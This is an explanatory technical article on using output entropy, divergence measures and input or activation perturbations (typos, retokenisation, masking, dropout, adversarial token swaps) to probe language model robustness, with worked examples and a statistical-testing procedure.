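# Input perturbation and output entropy as probes of language model robustness

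## Next-token distributions, entropy and perturbations

A language model takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word, part of a word or punctuation mark) that could come next. These probabilities form the model's output distribution. The entropy of this distribution measures how spread out it is. Entropy is low when one token has nearly all the probability and high when many tokens share it. To test how stable a model's predictions are, researchers deliberately change something, such as a letter in the prompt or a vector inside the network, then run the model again and compare the two distributions. This change is called a perturbation, and the entropy after it minus the entropy before it is the entropy response, ΔH.

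The aim is to learn about robustness, the extent to which a model keeps its correct behaviour under a perturbation of stated type and strength. Few studies report ΔH. Most report accuracy or a related quantity, which does not always change with entropy.

### From a sentence to a distribution

Before a language model sees the unfinished sentence "A young swan is a", a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Many vocabularies are built by byte-pair encoding, which repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring symbols in a large body of text into a new symbol (Berman and Stapleton, 2026, *A path to natural language through tokenisation and transformers*). Frequent words end up as single tokens, while rare ones stay in pieces. GPT-2, a model that OpenAI released in 2019, starts the merging from 256 byte values, so its tokenizer can encode any string.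 *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, by Radford, Wu and colleagues, gives its vocabulary size as 50,257 tokens. If each word is one token, the example sentence becomes five integers.

The model then looks up each integer in a table and gets a vector, the token's embedding, which has 768 entries in the smallest GPT-2 and 1,600 in the largest. GPT-2 adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. Each position then holds a running vector, and every layer reads that vector, computes something from it and adds the result back. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running vector the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Within each layer, attention moves information between positions, so that the final "a" can receive information from "young" and "swan", and then a small network called an MLP works on each position separately.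 GPT-2 and most current chat models are decoder-only transformers, in which a position cannot draw on later ones. After the last layer, the vector at the final position is the sum of its starting vector and everything the layers added to it.

Before computing the scores, the model normalises the last residual vector to a standard size. Elhage and colleagues leave normalisation out of their account because, up to a variable scaling, they can fold it into the neighbouring weights, but some perturbations alter that scaling. If a perturbation doubles the vector's length, normalisation undoes the doubling and the output stays almost exactly the same, whereas a change in the vector's direction remains after normalisation. A doubling at an earlier layer cancels less completely, because in GPT-2 each later layer normalises its own input and so adds a contribution of about the usual size to a stream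 that is now twice as long.

Finally the model multiplies the normalised vector by a matrix with one row per token in the vocabulary. This gives every token a score, its logit. The softmax function turns the logits zᵢ into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Suppose the vocabulary held only "cygnet", "bird", "duck" and "chick", with logits 1.95, 0, 0 and 0. The exponentials are about 7, 1, 1 and 1, so the probabilities are about 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The probabilities depend only on the gaps between logits, so adding 5 to all four logits leaves them unchanged. Widening the gap between "cygnet" and the other words makes "cygnet" more probable.

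### Entropy and its range

The entropy of the output distribution is

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

with the sum running over the whole vocabulary. The natural logarithm gives the answer in nats and the base-2 logarithm gives it in bits; one nat is about 1.44 bits. In the swan example the first token contributes 0.7 × ln(1/0.7), about 0.25, and each of the others 0.1 × ln 10, about 0.23, for a total of 0.940 nats. An even spread over the four tokens gives ln 4, or 1.386 nats. Raising e to the entropy makes these numbers easier to picture: the first distribution is as uncertain as a choice among 2.6 equally likely tokens, the second as a choice among 4.

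Entropy is zero when one token has probability 1, which a softmax over finite logits can approach but never reach. It is highest, at ln V, when all V tokens in the vocabulary have probability 1/V. For GPT-2, the maximum is ln 50,257, or about 10.82 nats. Google's Gemma 4 has a vocabulary of 262k entries according to the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), and *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization* (2026) lists exactly 262,144 for the E4B version, which makes the maximum 12.48 nats. This is 1.65 nats higher than GPT-2's maximum, so an entropy of 5 nats is a smaller share of the maximum for Gemma 4 than for GPT-2.

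If a model lost all its context, its output entropy would probably still be well below the maximum, because some tokens are common in any context. Berman and Stapleton estimate the entropy of a collection of newsgroup posts from the frequency ranking alone, ignoring context, and get 8.05 nats. Elhage and colleagues describe a related case, a transformer with no layers. It can use only the current token, so the best it can do is reproduce how often each token follows that one.

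Entropy also does not depend on which token has which probability. If a perturbation moves the 0.7 from "cygnet" to "duck", the answer becomes wrong but ΔH is zero. If it flattens the distribution to 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, the top answer is still right but entropy rises to 1.33 nats. For this reason, many studies report Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence, a bounded measure of how far two distributions differ, or negative log-likelihood (NLL), which is minus the log of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next.

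### What perturbations act on and what they change

A perturbation can be applied at any stage of the pass just described. The table groups common perturbations by what they act on and the property they mainly change.

| Acts on | Information present | Vector length | Vector direction | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Characters | delete or replace letters | indirectly | indirectly | swap neighbouring letters |
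| Tokens | delete, blank or replace tokens | indirectly | indirectly | shuffle tokens |
| Embeddings | set entries to zero | rescale | rotate, add noise | permute coordinates |
| Activations | set entries to zero, block attention to a token | rescale | rotate, add noise | permute coordinates |

The columns overlap in practice. Added noise usually changes both a vector's length and its direction, while permuting the coordinates keeps the length but generally changes the direction. Someone typing a prompt cannot rotate an activation (any vector computed inside the model), so the lower rows are less relevant to everyday use. However, those perturbations are easier to control because a rotation changes only the direction.

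*Beyond Confidence* (2026) perturbs the final hidden state, h. It writes the output distribution as softmax(Wh), where W is the output matrix, adds a small vector Δh to h, and measures how large Δh can get before the distribution changes unacceptably. If h is the vector after normalisation, its length affects the distribution, because doubling h doubles every logit. In the swan example, this raises the probability of "cygnet" from 0.7 to 0.94 and cuts entropy from 0.940 to 0.284 nats. Doubling the vector just before normalisation would have almost no effect.

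Describing a perturbation's strength requires both a rate and the unit it applies to, such as characters or tokens. Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Perturbations Propagate*, applied six text perturbations to Wikipedia passages, including random character substitution and random token substitution, each at a rate p. At p = 5%, the smallest GPT-2's mean NLL rose from 3.92 to 6.10 with character substitution but only to 4.81 with token substitution. Much of that difference arises because words contain several characters. If each letter has a 5% chance of changing, a five-letter word has a 23% chance of containing at least one change.

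Some perturbations should change the output. Moradi and Samwald (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations*, define robustness to cover both changes that should make no difference and changes that a system should reflect in its answer, such as an added "not". Deleting "young" from the swan sentence means that "cygnet" is no longer the obvious continuation, so a shift in the distribution is correct, and a rise in entropy may be too.

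### Retokenisation

Character edits can also change how a word is tokenized, which the table does not show. In *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025) inserted a letter into "young" to make "youneg". The correct word is a single token, but the misspelling is not in the vocabulary, so the tokenizer splits it into "you" and "neg". One extra letter therefore replaces the embedding of "young" with those of a pronoun and a meaningless fragment. Everything after the typo also shifts by one position, so the prediction comes from the sixth position instead of the fifth. A fair comparison has to use the entropy at the last token of each input.

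Retokenisation is the change in how text splits into tokens after an edit. Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026) measured its size across five families of tokenizer in *When Is Noise Response Universal?* At a 10% corruption rate, one character edit altered about 2.7 to 3.7 tokens, while deleting a word altered 1.0 to 1.7. The number of tokens altered depends on the tokenizer, which complicates comparisons between model families.

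The typo "youneg" changes the spelling and also makes the token sequence longer. To separate these effects, Tsuji and colleagues built a control set of correctly spelled words split in unusual ways, such as "y" followed by "oung". Tokenizers also split some correctly spelled words in normal use. *Broken Words, Broken Performance* (2025) gives the example of "Ostriches", which one tokenizer splits into four tokens, and finds that models generally do better on inputs where no word is split. That comparison is weaker evidence about the effect of splitting itself, because split words tend to be rarer, and rare words may be harder anyway.

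### Random and adversarial perturbations

Random perturbations are changes sampled at random by a fixed procedure, whereas adversarial perturbations are found by searching for the changes that most harm a particular model's performance. Moradi and Samwald regard adversarial perturbations as worst cases that seldom occur in ordinary use. Many attacks also require access to the model's weights.

Chan and colleagues compared adversarial and random token replacement using a version of HotFlip, an attack that replaces tokens. The attack picks positions at random. At each one it uses the gradient of the loss (the direction in which a small change to the embedding would raise the NLL fastest) to shortlist 50 replacement tokens, tries them all, and keeps the one that raises the NLL most, if any does. The control puts a randomly drawn token at every position the attack changed, so the two versions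 differ only in the choice of replacement. With edits at up to 30% of positions, the smallest GPT-2 had a mean NLL of 8.52 under random replacement and 11.03 under attack. The attack also raised the NLL more than random replacement did at 5%, and the same held for the other five models.

We can also infer something about entropy from GPT-2's score of 11.03, although the score is not itself an entropy. A model that spread its probability evenly over all 50,257 tokens would score 10.82 on any text. GPT-2 did worse, so at some positions it must have put its probability on the wrong tokens rather than spreading it out. The size of the effect calls for caution because the score, as defined, appears to be computed over the edited text, which would make the attacker's own improbable tokens part of what GPT-2 has to predict. Still, heavy damage does not require a flat distribution, so a study that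 looked only for rising entropy could miss it.

### From accuracy to internal states

In 2021 the usual way to test a model on noisy text was to score its answers. Moradi and Samwald fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa, XLNet and ELMo on clean data for five tasks, then applied fourteen kinds of noise to the test questions. On question classification, replacing one letter with its neighbour on the keyboard lowered RoBERTa's F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall) from 93.1 to 76.3. Twenty human readers judged 94% of the samples with supposedly harmless noise to be understandable and unchanged in meaning. On the same task, character noise lowered ELMo's score by 8.8 points on average and RoBERTa's by 17.1. ELMo builds its words from characters, so this was an early hint that the way a model splits text matters, though ELMo also differs from the others in many other ways. Such scores reflect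 a change in a model's predictions only when it affects the answer. Tao and colleagues instead compared whole next-token distributions from 18 decoder-only models, arguing that accuracy also reflects the structure of the task. Their method needs every probability, which limits it to models with open weights. Tsuji and colleagues, and later Chan and colleagues, also examined hidden states, neurons and attention heads (the parallel units within an attention layer).

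Measuring how a perturbation changes a model's output tests its behaviour, but many different mechanisms could produce the same result. Studying the model's internals addresses this limitation. At a 30% rate in GPT-2, Chan and colleagues found that random token and random word substitution changed the generated text by nearly the same amount, 0.58 and 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the NLL was 8.57 in one case and 7.38 in the other. Neither measure identifies which computation failed.

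Interventions on a model's internals need the same care. Tsuji and colleagues switched off the 0.5% of neurons in Gemma 2 2B that responded most specifically to typos, by setting their outputs to zero. Accuracy on a word-guessing task with one typo fell from 0.86 to 0.73, whereas it was 0.87 with randomly chosen neurons switched off. This doesn't show that the typo-responsive neurons only correct typos, because switching them off also cut accuracy on clean text from 1.00 to 0.84. Tsuji and colleagues conclude that these neurons probably also handle grammar and word structure in general.

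## Measuring how entropy responds

A researcher who runs a model locally can read the probability of every token, and so can compute the model's entropy on a given text exactly. To measure ΔH, the researcher runs the model with and without the perturbation and takes the difference in entropy. The uncertainty comes from the choice of texts and from which letters or activation entries the perturbation happens to change, so the procedure averages over both.

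### The procedure

1. Choose a set of texts and fix the model and the temperature.
2. Run the model on each clean text and record the entropy of its predictions.
3. Choose a perturbation and several strengths, including zero. At each strength, perturb every text several times with different random seeds.
4. Run the model on each perturbed version.
5. Match each prediction in the perturbed run with the corresponding prediction in the clean run.
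6. At each matched position, compute ΔH = H(perturbed) − H(clean).
7. Average ΔH over the positions in a text, then over seeds, then over texts.
8. Compute a confidence interval from the variation between texts, and plot the mean against strength.

The run at zero strength is a check, because ΔH should be zero there apart from rounding error. If it isn't, something other than the perturbation differs between the two runs. Rounding can matter because many models compute in 16-bit formats. In bfloat16, a common one, neighbouring values between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, which is coarse for a logit. *Persistent Depth Ordering amid Shifting Block-Bypass Responses in Language Model Pretraining* (2026) computes its output measures in 32-bit precision.

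Researchers need to test several perturbation strengths because damage doesn't always grow steadily. When Chan and colleagues replaced random characters in the smallest GPT-2's input, mean NLL was 7.21 at a 30% rate but only 6.73 at 50%, so a test at 50% alone would have missed the peak. NLL fell possibly because heavily corrupted text breaks into short fragments, which are easier to guess than whole words. Testing several strengths also lets researchers compare models by the shape of their response, as Tao and colleagues do with the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean).

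For activations, strength is usually the size of the change relative to the vector it alters. *Persistent Depth Ordering* measures the effect of skipping one of a model's layers, early in training and at the end. Skipping a layer changes the residual stream by different relative amounts at the two stages, so the study multiplies the smaller relative change by 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1 and rescales both changes to that size. Changes of equal size can still have different effects. According to *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a random vector does less damage than a meaningful one of the same length, so that study adjusts the random vector's length until both vectors cause the same average JS divergence. JS divergence then can't serve as the outcome, but ΔH still can.

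### Which positions to compare

In a decoder-only model, an edit does not change any earlier prediction. If the only edit in a 100-token text is at token 81, ΔH is exactly zero for the first 80 predictions. If ΔH averages 0.5 nats over the other 20, the average over the whole text is 0.1 nats. Moving the edit towards the start would raise this average even if the model were no more sensitive. He, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning-preserved Efficient Distillation of Large Language Models via Activation-aware Initialization*, average entropy over all positions and then over texts, which suits their purpose of comparing compressed models on unaltered text. For a perturbation study, it makes more sense to start averaging at the first edit.

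Using only the last position avoids this dilution and is the natural choice when the next token is the answer to a question. But it gives only one number per text, so the average needs more texts. Averaging ΔH over positions lets a rise of 1 nat at one position cancel a fall of 1 nat at another. Reporting the mean of |ΔH| as well would reveal the cancellation. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* reports both the mean and the maximum of its JS divergence over positions.

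Matching is harder when the edit changes the number of tokens. Chan and colleagues cut every sequence to 128 tokens to compare hidden states, but they warn that this equalises only the lengths. After a few typos, the 60th token of the two versions may belong to different words. A cleaner solution is to perturb only the prompt and then feed the model the same continuation in both runs, a technique called teacher forcing, so that the continuation's tokens match one for one. The drawback is that the continuation may give back some of the information that the perturbation removed. ΔH would then shrink as the continuation goes on, so it helps to report it by distance from the prompt as well as on average.

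### Units and temperature

Dividing entropy by its maximum, ln V, where V is the vocabulary size, gives a number between 0 and 1. Within a single model, this only changes the scale. Between models, it makes a modest difference. For example, a response of 0.5 nats is 4.6% of the maximum for GPT-2 and 4.0% for Gemma 4. He and colleagues list vocabularies of 128,256 tokens for Llama 3.2 3B and 151,936 for Qwen2.5 3B. The maximum entropies of these two models are even closer, at 11.76 and 11.93 nats.

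This division also does not correct for differences between tokenizers, which are a larger problem. A tokenizer that cuts text into longer pieces leaves more to predict at each step, so entropy per token covers different amounts of text in different models. Chan and colleagues give a similar warning about NLL per token, and subtracting each model's clean score does not remove the problem. Normalisation matters more for attention entropy, which describes how widely an attention head spreads its attention over earlier tokens. Its maximum grows with position, so Chan and colleagues divide by the maximum at each position. They also write the change in this normalised entropy as ΔH, but it is a different quantity from the ΔH of the output distribution.

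Temperature, T, divides every logit before the softmax. Low temperatures sharpen the distribution and high temperatures flatten it. Flattening the swan distribution from (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) to (0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2) gives a ΔH of 0.392 nats at T = 1. The same change in logits gives 0.870 nats at T = 0.5 and 0.099 at T = 2. As T approaches zero, both distributions put all their probability on "cygnet", so ΔH goes to zero. Two studies can therefore report very different responses for identical models if they use different temperatures. T = 1 is the sensible default because it leaves the model's probabilities unchanged.

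Clean entropy also limits how much ΔH can vary, since a prediction near zero entropy has little room to fall and one near the maximum has little room to rise. If one model is more confident than another on clean text, this alone may explain some of the difference in their ΔH. *Persistent Depth Ordering* handles a similar problem by sorting predictions into five groups by the gap between the top two logits in the intact model, then comparing predictions within the same group. Grouping predictions by clean entropy would serve the same purpose here.

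### Error bars

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard error of a mean score as the standard deviation divided by √n, and the 95% confidence interval as the mean plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. If 300 texts have a mean ΔH of 0.40 nats and a standard deviation of 1.2, the standard error is 0.069 and the interval is 0.26 to 0.54.

The n in this formula should be the number of texts. Counting 100 positions in each text as separate observations could shrink the standard error as much as tenfold, even though neighbouring predictions share most of their context and are far from independent. On DROP, a reading test that asks many questions about each passage, Miller found a standard error of 0.44 points when he treated the questions as independent and 1.34 when he grouped them by passage. But in *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a benchmark of research proposals, resampling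 whole groups of related comparisons widened the intervals by only 11–27%.

Measuring clean and perturbed entropy on the same texts makes ΔH more precise, since a text that is hard to predict when clean is usually hard to predict when perturbed. If the two entropies have equal variance and a correlation of 0.8, the variance of the mean difference is a fifth of what it would be with separate sets of texts. For the same reason, two models should be compared on the same perturbed texts, using the difference in ΔH on each text.

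A bootstrap can handle texts and seeds together. *Contrastive Decoding for Synthetic Data Generation in Low-Resource Language Modeling* (2025) draws test items at random with replacement, uses the same draw for every method, and averages over seeds within each draw. After 1,000 draws, the middle 95% of the differences between methods form the confidence interval. In a perturbation study, texts would replace the test items. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for simple averages.

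### Divergence, log-likelihood and the top token

Let p be the clean distribution and q the perturbed one. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is

KL(p‖q) = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the distributions p and q are identical. Swapping p and q generally changes its value. It is finite only if q gives some probability to every token that p does, a condition that *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (2026) includes in its definition. A softmax meets this condition in theory, but rounding tiny probabilities to zero can break it. The same paper uses Pinsker's inequality, which implies that if the KL divergence is D nats, the probability of any token or set of tokens differs by at most √(D/2) between p and q. With D = 0.02, the limit is 0.1.

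JS divergence compares both distributions with their average, m = (p + q)/2:

JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m)

JS divergence is symmetric and lies between 0 and ln 2, or 0.693 nats. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) gives these properties as reasons to prefer it to KL divergence, along with its numerical stability when the distributions barely overlap. Expanding the logarithms shows that JS divergence is the entropy of the average distribution minus the average of the two entropies, JS = H(m) − ½[H(p) + H(q)].

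If the text continues with token x, the perturbed model's NLL is −log q(x). Top-1 match is the share of positions where p and q have the same most probable token.

Cross-entropy connects entropy, KL divergence and NLL. It is the average NLL of q when the next token really follows p, which is −Σ pᵢ log qᵢ. Replacing log qᵢ with log pᵢ − log(pᵢ/qᵢ) splits the sum in two:

−Σ pᵢ log qᵢ = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ + Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ) = H(p) + KL(p‖q)

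Let r be the distribution of the tokens that actually follow the clean text. By the same identity, the model's expected NLL is H(r) + KL(r‖p) on the clean run and H(r) + KL(r‖q) on the perturbed run. If the perturbation doesn't change the tokens to be predicted, H(r) cancels, and the expected change in NLL is KL(r‖q) − KL(r‖p). The model's entropy, H(q), does not appear in this expression. A rise in NLL means that the model's predictions have moved further from the real text, but the model may have become either more or less certain.

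### The four-token example

The two changes to the swan distribution show how much the measures can differ. Moving the 0.7 from "cygnet" to "duck" turns (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) into (0.1, 0.1, 0.7, 0.1), while flattening the original distribution gives (0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2).

| Measure | 0.7 moves to "duck" | Distribution flattens |
|---|---|---|
| ΔH | 0 | +0.392 |
| KL(p‖q) | 1.168 | 0.184 |
| JS(p, q) | 0.253 | 0.046 |
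| Change in NLL if "cygnet" comes next | +1.946 | +0.560 |
| Same top token | no | yes |

All values except those in the last row are in nats. The two distributions in the first column average to (0.4, 0.1, 0.4, 0.1). The KL divergence from either one to this average is 0.7 ln(0.7/0.4) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.4) = 0.253, so their JS divergence is also 0.253. Moving the 0.7 is the bigger change by every measure except ΔH, which measures a change in spread, not content.

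Neither KL nor JS divergence shows whether the model became more or less certain, or whether its predictions improved. *A Token-Level Analysis of Sampled-Token Reverse-KL On-Policy Distillation* (2026) notes that JS divergence summarises the full distributions but discards direction. NLL depends on which token comes next, so if the text continued with "duck", moving the 0.7 would lower NLL by 1.946 nats and look like an improvement. Top-1 match does not detect the flattening at all, yet it counts a switch from 0.41 against 0.40 to 0.40 against 0.41 as a complete change. *Persistent Depth Ordering* therefore also tracks how much of the gap between the top two logits remains.

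Entropy is also unusually sensitive to improbable tokens. Suppose a perturbation takes 0.05 of probability from "cygnet" and spreads it evenly over 50,000 other tokens that previously had almost none, so that each gets one in a million. ΔH is +0.72 nats, nearly twice the increase from the flattening, although "cygnet" still has a probability of 0.65 and the JS divergence is only 0.018.

This affects how much of the vocabulary a study can safely ignore. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) computes JS divergence from only the top 20, 50 or 100 tokens of each distribution, rescaled to sum to 1. That is often a fair approximation. In the high-divergence samples that *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization* inspected, 20 tokens accounted for over 90% of the total divergence. Truncating the vocabulary is much riskier for ΔH. In the example just given,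 using only the top 20 tokens would leave out nearly all of the added entropy.

### Rényi entropy

Rényi entropy has a setting, α, that controls how much improbable tokens count:

H_α(p) = log(Σ pᵢ^α) / (1 − α)

Rényi entropy gives more weight to rare tokens when α is below 1 and to common ones when α is above 1. As α approaches 1, the formula approaches Shannon entropy. The clean swan distribution has a Rényi entropy of 1.159 nats at α = ½ and 0.654 nats at α = 2, and its Shannon entropy is 0.940 nats. Flattening the distribution raises the Rényi entropy by 0.201 nats at α = ½ and 0.619 nats at α = 2, and the Shannon entropy by 0.392 nats, so the size of an entropy response depends on α. Moving the 0.7 to "duck" still leaves the entropy unchanged at every α.

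Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Salience of Low-Probability Tokens for AI-Generated Text Detection*, use Rényi entropy to tell machine-written text from human writing. Paraphrasing can replace a likely word with an unlikely one, which makes a detector based on log-probability unstable. They prove that Rényi entropy is more stable under a specific kind of change. One token's probability falls by a factor γ greater than 1, and all the others grow in proportion to fill the gap. The proposition requires α to be positive and different from 1. It also requires the token to start with a probability of at most τ, where τ is no more than (S/2)^(1/α) and S is the sum Σ pᵢ^α. The token's log-probability then changes by exactly log γ, while the change in Rényi entropy is at most

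(1 / |1 − α|) × max[ ατ(1 − 1/γ) / (1 − τ), 2τ^α(1 − γ^(−α)) / S ]

As an example, take α = 2 and a cut in the probability of "duck" from 0.1 to 0.01. S is 0.52, so τ can be as high as 0.51. The proposition therefore applies to "duck", but not to "cygnet", which has a probability of 0.7. After the cut, the other three probabilities grow by a tenth, to 0.77, 0.11 and 0.11. The log-probability of "duck" falls by 2.303 nats, while Rényi entropy falls by 0.171, within the bound of 0.2. If a token that starts at 0.001 were also cut tenfold, its log-probability would still fall by 2.303, but the bound would be about 0.002.

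The proposition covers only some entropies and some perturbations. It excludes Shannon entropy, because the factor 1/|1 − α| grows without limit as α approaches 1. Shannon entropy falls by only 0.208 nats in this example and may well behave similarly in general, but that needs a separate proof. More importantly, the proposition describes a change to one token's probability, with the others keeping their proportions. A typo or a noisy activation can change thousands of logits at once, in no fixed proportion, and the proposition does not bound the entropy response in that case.

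### When only generated text is available

Some models return only text, so a researcher sees random samples from the output distribution but not the probabilities. Two responses to the same prompt will often differ even without a perturbation. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for evaluation statistics, points out that one model's scores on two runs of the same test can differ by more than the reported gap between two models.

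Counting how often each response appears is a poor way to estimate entropy here, because long responses almost never repeat word for word and an estimate from n samples cannot exceed ln n (3.00 nats for 20 samples). In *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) instead test whether a perturbation has changed the distribution over whole responses, comparing responses by meaning. They call the method distribution-based perturbation analysis.

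Suppose a researcher collects 20 responses to the clean prompt and 20 to the perturbed one. A separate embedding model turns each response into a vector, and the cosine of the angle between two vectors measures how similar the responses are. The similarities among the 190 pairs of clean responses form the null distribution, P₀, which describes how much responses vary without perturbation. The similarities among the 400 pairs that combine a clean response with a perturbed one form a second distribution, P₁. The effect size, ω, is the JS divergence between P₀ and P₁.

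Even a useless perturbation would give an ω above zero, because the two sets of scores come from finite samples. The test therefore needs to know how large ω gets by chance. If the perturbation has no effect, the labels "clean" and "perturbed" are arbitrary, and any split of the 40 responses into two groups of 20 is as good as the real one. The test makes B random splits, recomputes ω for each, and counts how many values are at least as large as the real one. The p-value is

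p = (1 + count) / (1 + B)

With 999 splits and a count of 12, p is 0.013. The test shuffles whole responses rather than similarity scores because each response contributes to many scores, so the scores are correlated. Reusing the 40 responses also avoids further calls to the model, which are usually the main expense.

Rauba and colleagues tried the test on a healthcare question, adding instructions such as "Act as a doctor" or "Act as a comedian". They expected four medical roles to have no effect on the answers and four other roles to change them. For GPT-4, none of the medical roles had a significant effect at the 0.05 level, and two of the others did. For GPT-2, two medical roles had a significant effect, but the comedian role did not. They conclude that smaller models are less robust, but Llama 3.1 8B, which they class as small, is a counterexample. In their table, none of the medical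 roles had a significant effect on its answers and three of the others did, which fits their expectations better than GPT-4's results do.

The effect size should be reported with its p-value. An ω of 0.28 was significant for the small model SmolLM-135M when it was told to act as a child, but not for Mistral-7B when it was told to act as a conference reviewer. Testing many perturbations also raises the chance of a false alarm. With eight independent tests at the 0.05 level, the chance of at least one is 34%, even if no perturbation has an effect. Rauba and colleagues suggest the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, here lowering it to 0.00625.

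The choice of embedding model matters even more. In one comparison, three of the eight roles had a significant effect with OpenAI's ada-002, while all eight did with each of three alternative models, including the doctor and the nurse. In a separate comparison, replacing JS divergence with another distance raised the count from two to eight. The ranking of roles was steadier, with the child and the comedian near the top in most cases. Prompt length also mattered, and no role had a significant effect in prompts of 800 or 900 tokens. A non-significant result therefore means only that the test did not detect a change with the embedding model, distance and number of samples used.

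The test also cannot distinguish a change in content from a change in spread. Similarity between clean and perturbed responses falls whether the perturbed responses settle on a different answer or vary more widely around the old one. Comparing the perturbed responses with one another would help separate the two cases. If they are as similar to each other as the clean responses are, the content has probably changed. If they are less similar, the spread has grown, which is the closest equivalent to a positive ΔH that can be measured from generated text.

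## Masking and replacing tokens, and zeroing activations

Masking a word removes information the model could have used for its prediction. Most masking methods also put something in the word's place, such as an unfamiliar symbol or a wrong word, so ΔH combines the effect of losing the word with the effect of the substitute.

### Ways to mask a token

The table applies five methods to "young" in the sentence "A young swan is a".

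| Method | What the model processes | Position of "swan" |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | "A swan is a" | moves from 3 to 2 |
| Placeholder | "A ___ swan is a" | 3 |
| Blocked attention | the full sentence, but later positions cannot read from "young" | 3 |
| Random replacement | "A teapot swan is a" | 3 |
| Zeroed activations | the full sentence, with zeros in some entries of the vectors at "young" | 3 |

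Tao and colleagues applied deletion to the inputs of 18 models, but deletion often leaves ordinary text with no sign that a word is missing. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave models a document and a copy with some lines or numbers removed, and asked what was missing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the best models at the time, had an F1 score of 69.6%. Marking each gap with a placeholder improved performance by 35.7% on average. Fu and colleagues suggest that attention has trouble with gaps because it reads from positions, and a deleted line has no position. For the same reason, deletion need not make a model less certain. "A swan is a" has an obvious continuation, "bird", so entropy could even fall.

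A placeholder keeps every later token in its original position, which makes it easier to match predictions between the two runs. Blocking attention to a token also preserves positions, without adding a symbol. *On the Information Loss of Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) does this during training by setting the attention logits of masked tokens to minus infinity before the softmax. The exponential of minus infinity is zero, so a masked token gets no weight and the remaining weights are scaled up to sum to one. If a head gives three tokens weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, masking the first leaves 0.6 and 0.4 for the others. The block has to cover all later positions and all layers. If it covers only the final position, information about "young" can still reach that position through "swan", which attends to "young" in an earlier layer.

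Replacing a token with a random one adds false information. If the random token is "teapot", nothing marks it as noise, and the model may predict a continuation about crockery. In practice, the effect can be small. *SyntaxShap* (2024) tests explanations of a model's predictions by masking the tokens that an explanation ranks as unimportant, either by blocking attention to them or by replacing them with random tokens. The choice made little difference for Mistral 7B. For GPT-2, random tokens made the explanations look slightly less faithful, but the ranking of explanation methods stayed the same.

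### Why a placeholder is unfamiliar

Some models learn what a placeholder means during training. BERT learned to recover tokens that had been replaced with a special mask token. Masked diffusion models, which generate text by filling in masked positions, learn from a similar task. Their training replaces each token with the mask token with probability t, which ranges from 0 to 1, so they train on everything from intact to fully masked text. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes the result as a trained representation of "no information at this position".

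Most decoder-only models learn only to predict the next token of ordinary text, so they have no representation of a missing token. A padding token or an embedding full of zeros is an input that training did not cover, rather than an empty slot. It can affect the output much more than the loss of the original information does.

In *OmniTrace*, Yan, Guo and colleagues (2026) asked models questions about documents, each time supplying 15 passages and images, and then hid one passage at random. They fed the model its original answer again and measured how far the average log-probability of the answer's tokens fell. Replacing the passage with the same number of blank tokens lowered it by 0.03 nats per token. Replacing every token's embedding with one average embedding lowered it by 1.70 nats, whichever passage was hidden. Since both methods hide the same text, nearly all of the larger drop must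 come from the replacement itself. The two methods gave similar results on audio and video, so the problem also depends on the kind of input.

*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) is more favourable to placeholders. It replaces words such as "green" in "He is a green hand" with a mask token, and argues that this removes the word's meaning without creating unfamiliar input. That is reasonable for a model trained with the mask token, but for other models the assumption needs testing, for instance by checking whether a second placeholder gives a similar ΔH.

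Further training can also make a placeholder familiar. In *Token Masking Improves Transformer-Based Text Classification*, Xu, Bowen and Taheri (2025) trained two small decoder-only models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and TinyLlama-1.1B, to classify text in which a mask token replaced a random share of the words. With 10% of the words masked, the F1 score for identifying the language of each word rose from 0.936 to 0.939 for Qwen and from 0.950 to 0.952 for TinyLlama. The gains are small, but they show that decoder-only models can learn from masked text without losing accuracy. However, this training changes the model, so ΔH measured afterward reveals little about how the original model responds.

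### Zeroing activations with dropout

The usual way to zero activations at random is dropout. Each entry xᵢ of a vector becomes

- 0 with probability p
- xᵢ / (1 − p) with probability 1 − p

At p = 0.5, the vector (2, −1, 4, 3) might become (4, 0, 0, 6). Dividing by 1 − p keeps each entry's average value the same, because (1 − p) × xᵢ/(1 − p) = xᵢ. The average output can still change because the later layers and the softmax are nonlinear, so the average ΔH can be far from zero.

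Dropout changes both the length and the direction of a vector. The expected squared length grows by a factor of 1/(1 − p), and the expected squared size of the change is p/(1 − p) times the original squared length. For a vector with many entries, none of them dominant, the cosine of the angle between the old and new vectors is close to √(1 − p). Even a dropout rate of 0.1 turns the vector by about 18 degrees and makes a change about a third as long as the original vector. At p = 0.5, the angle is 45 degrees and the change is as long as the original vector.

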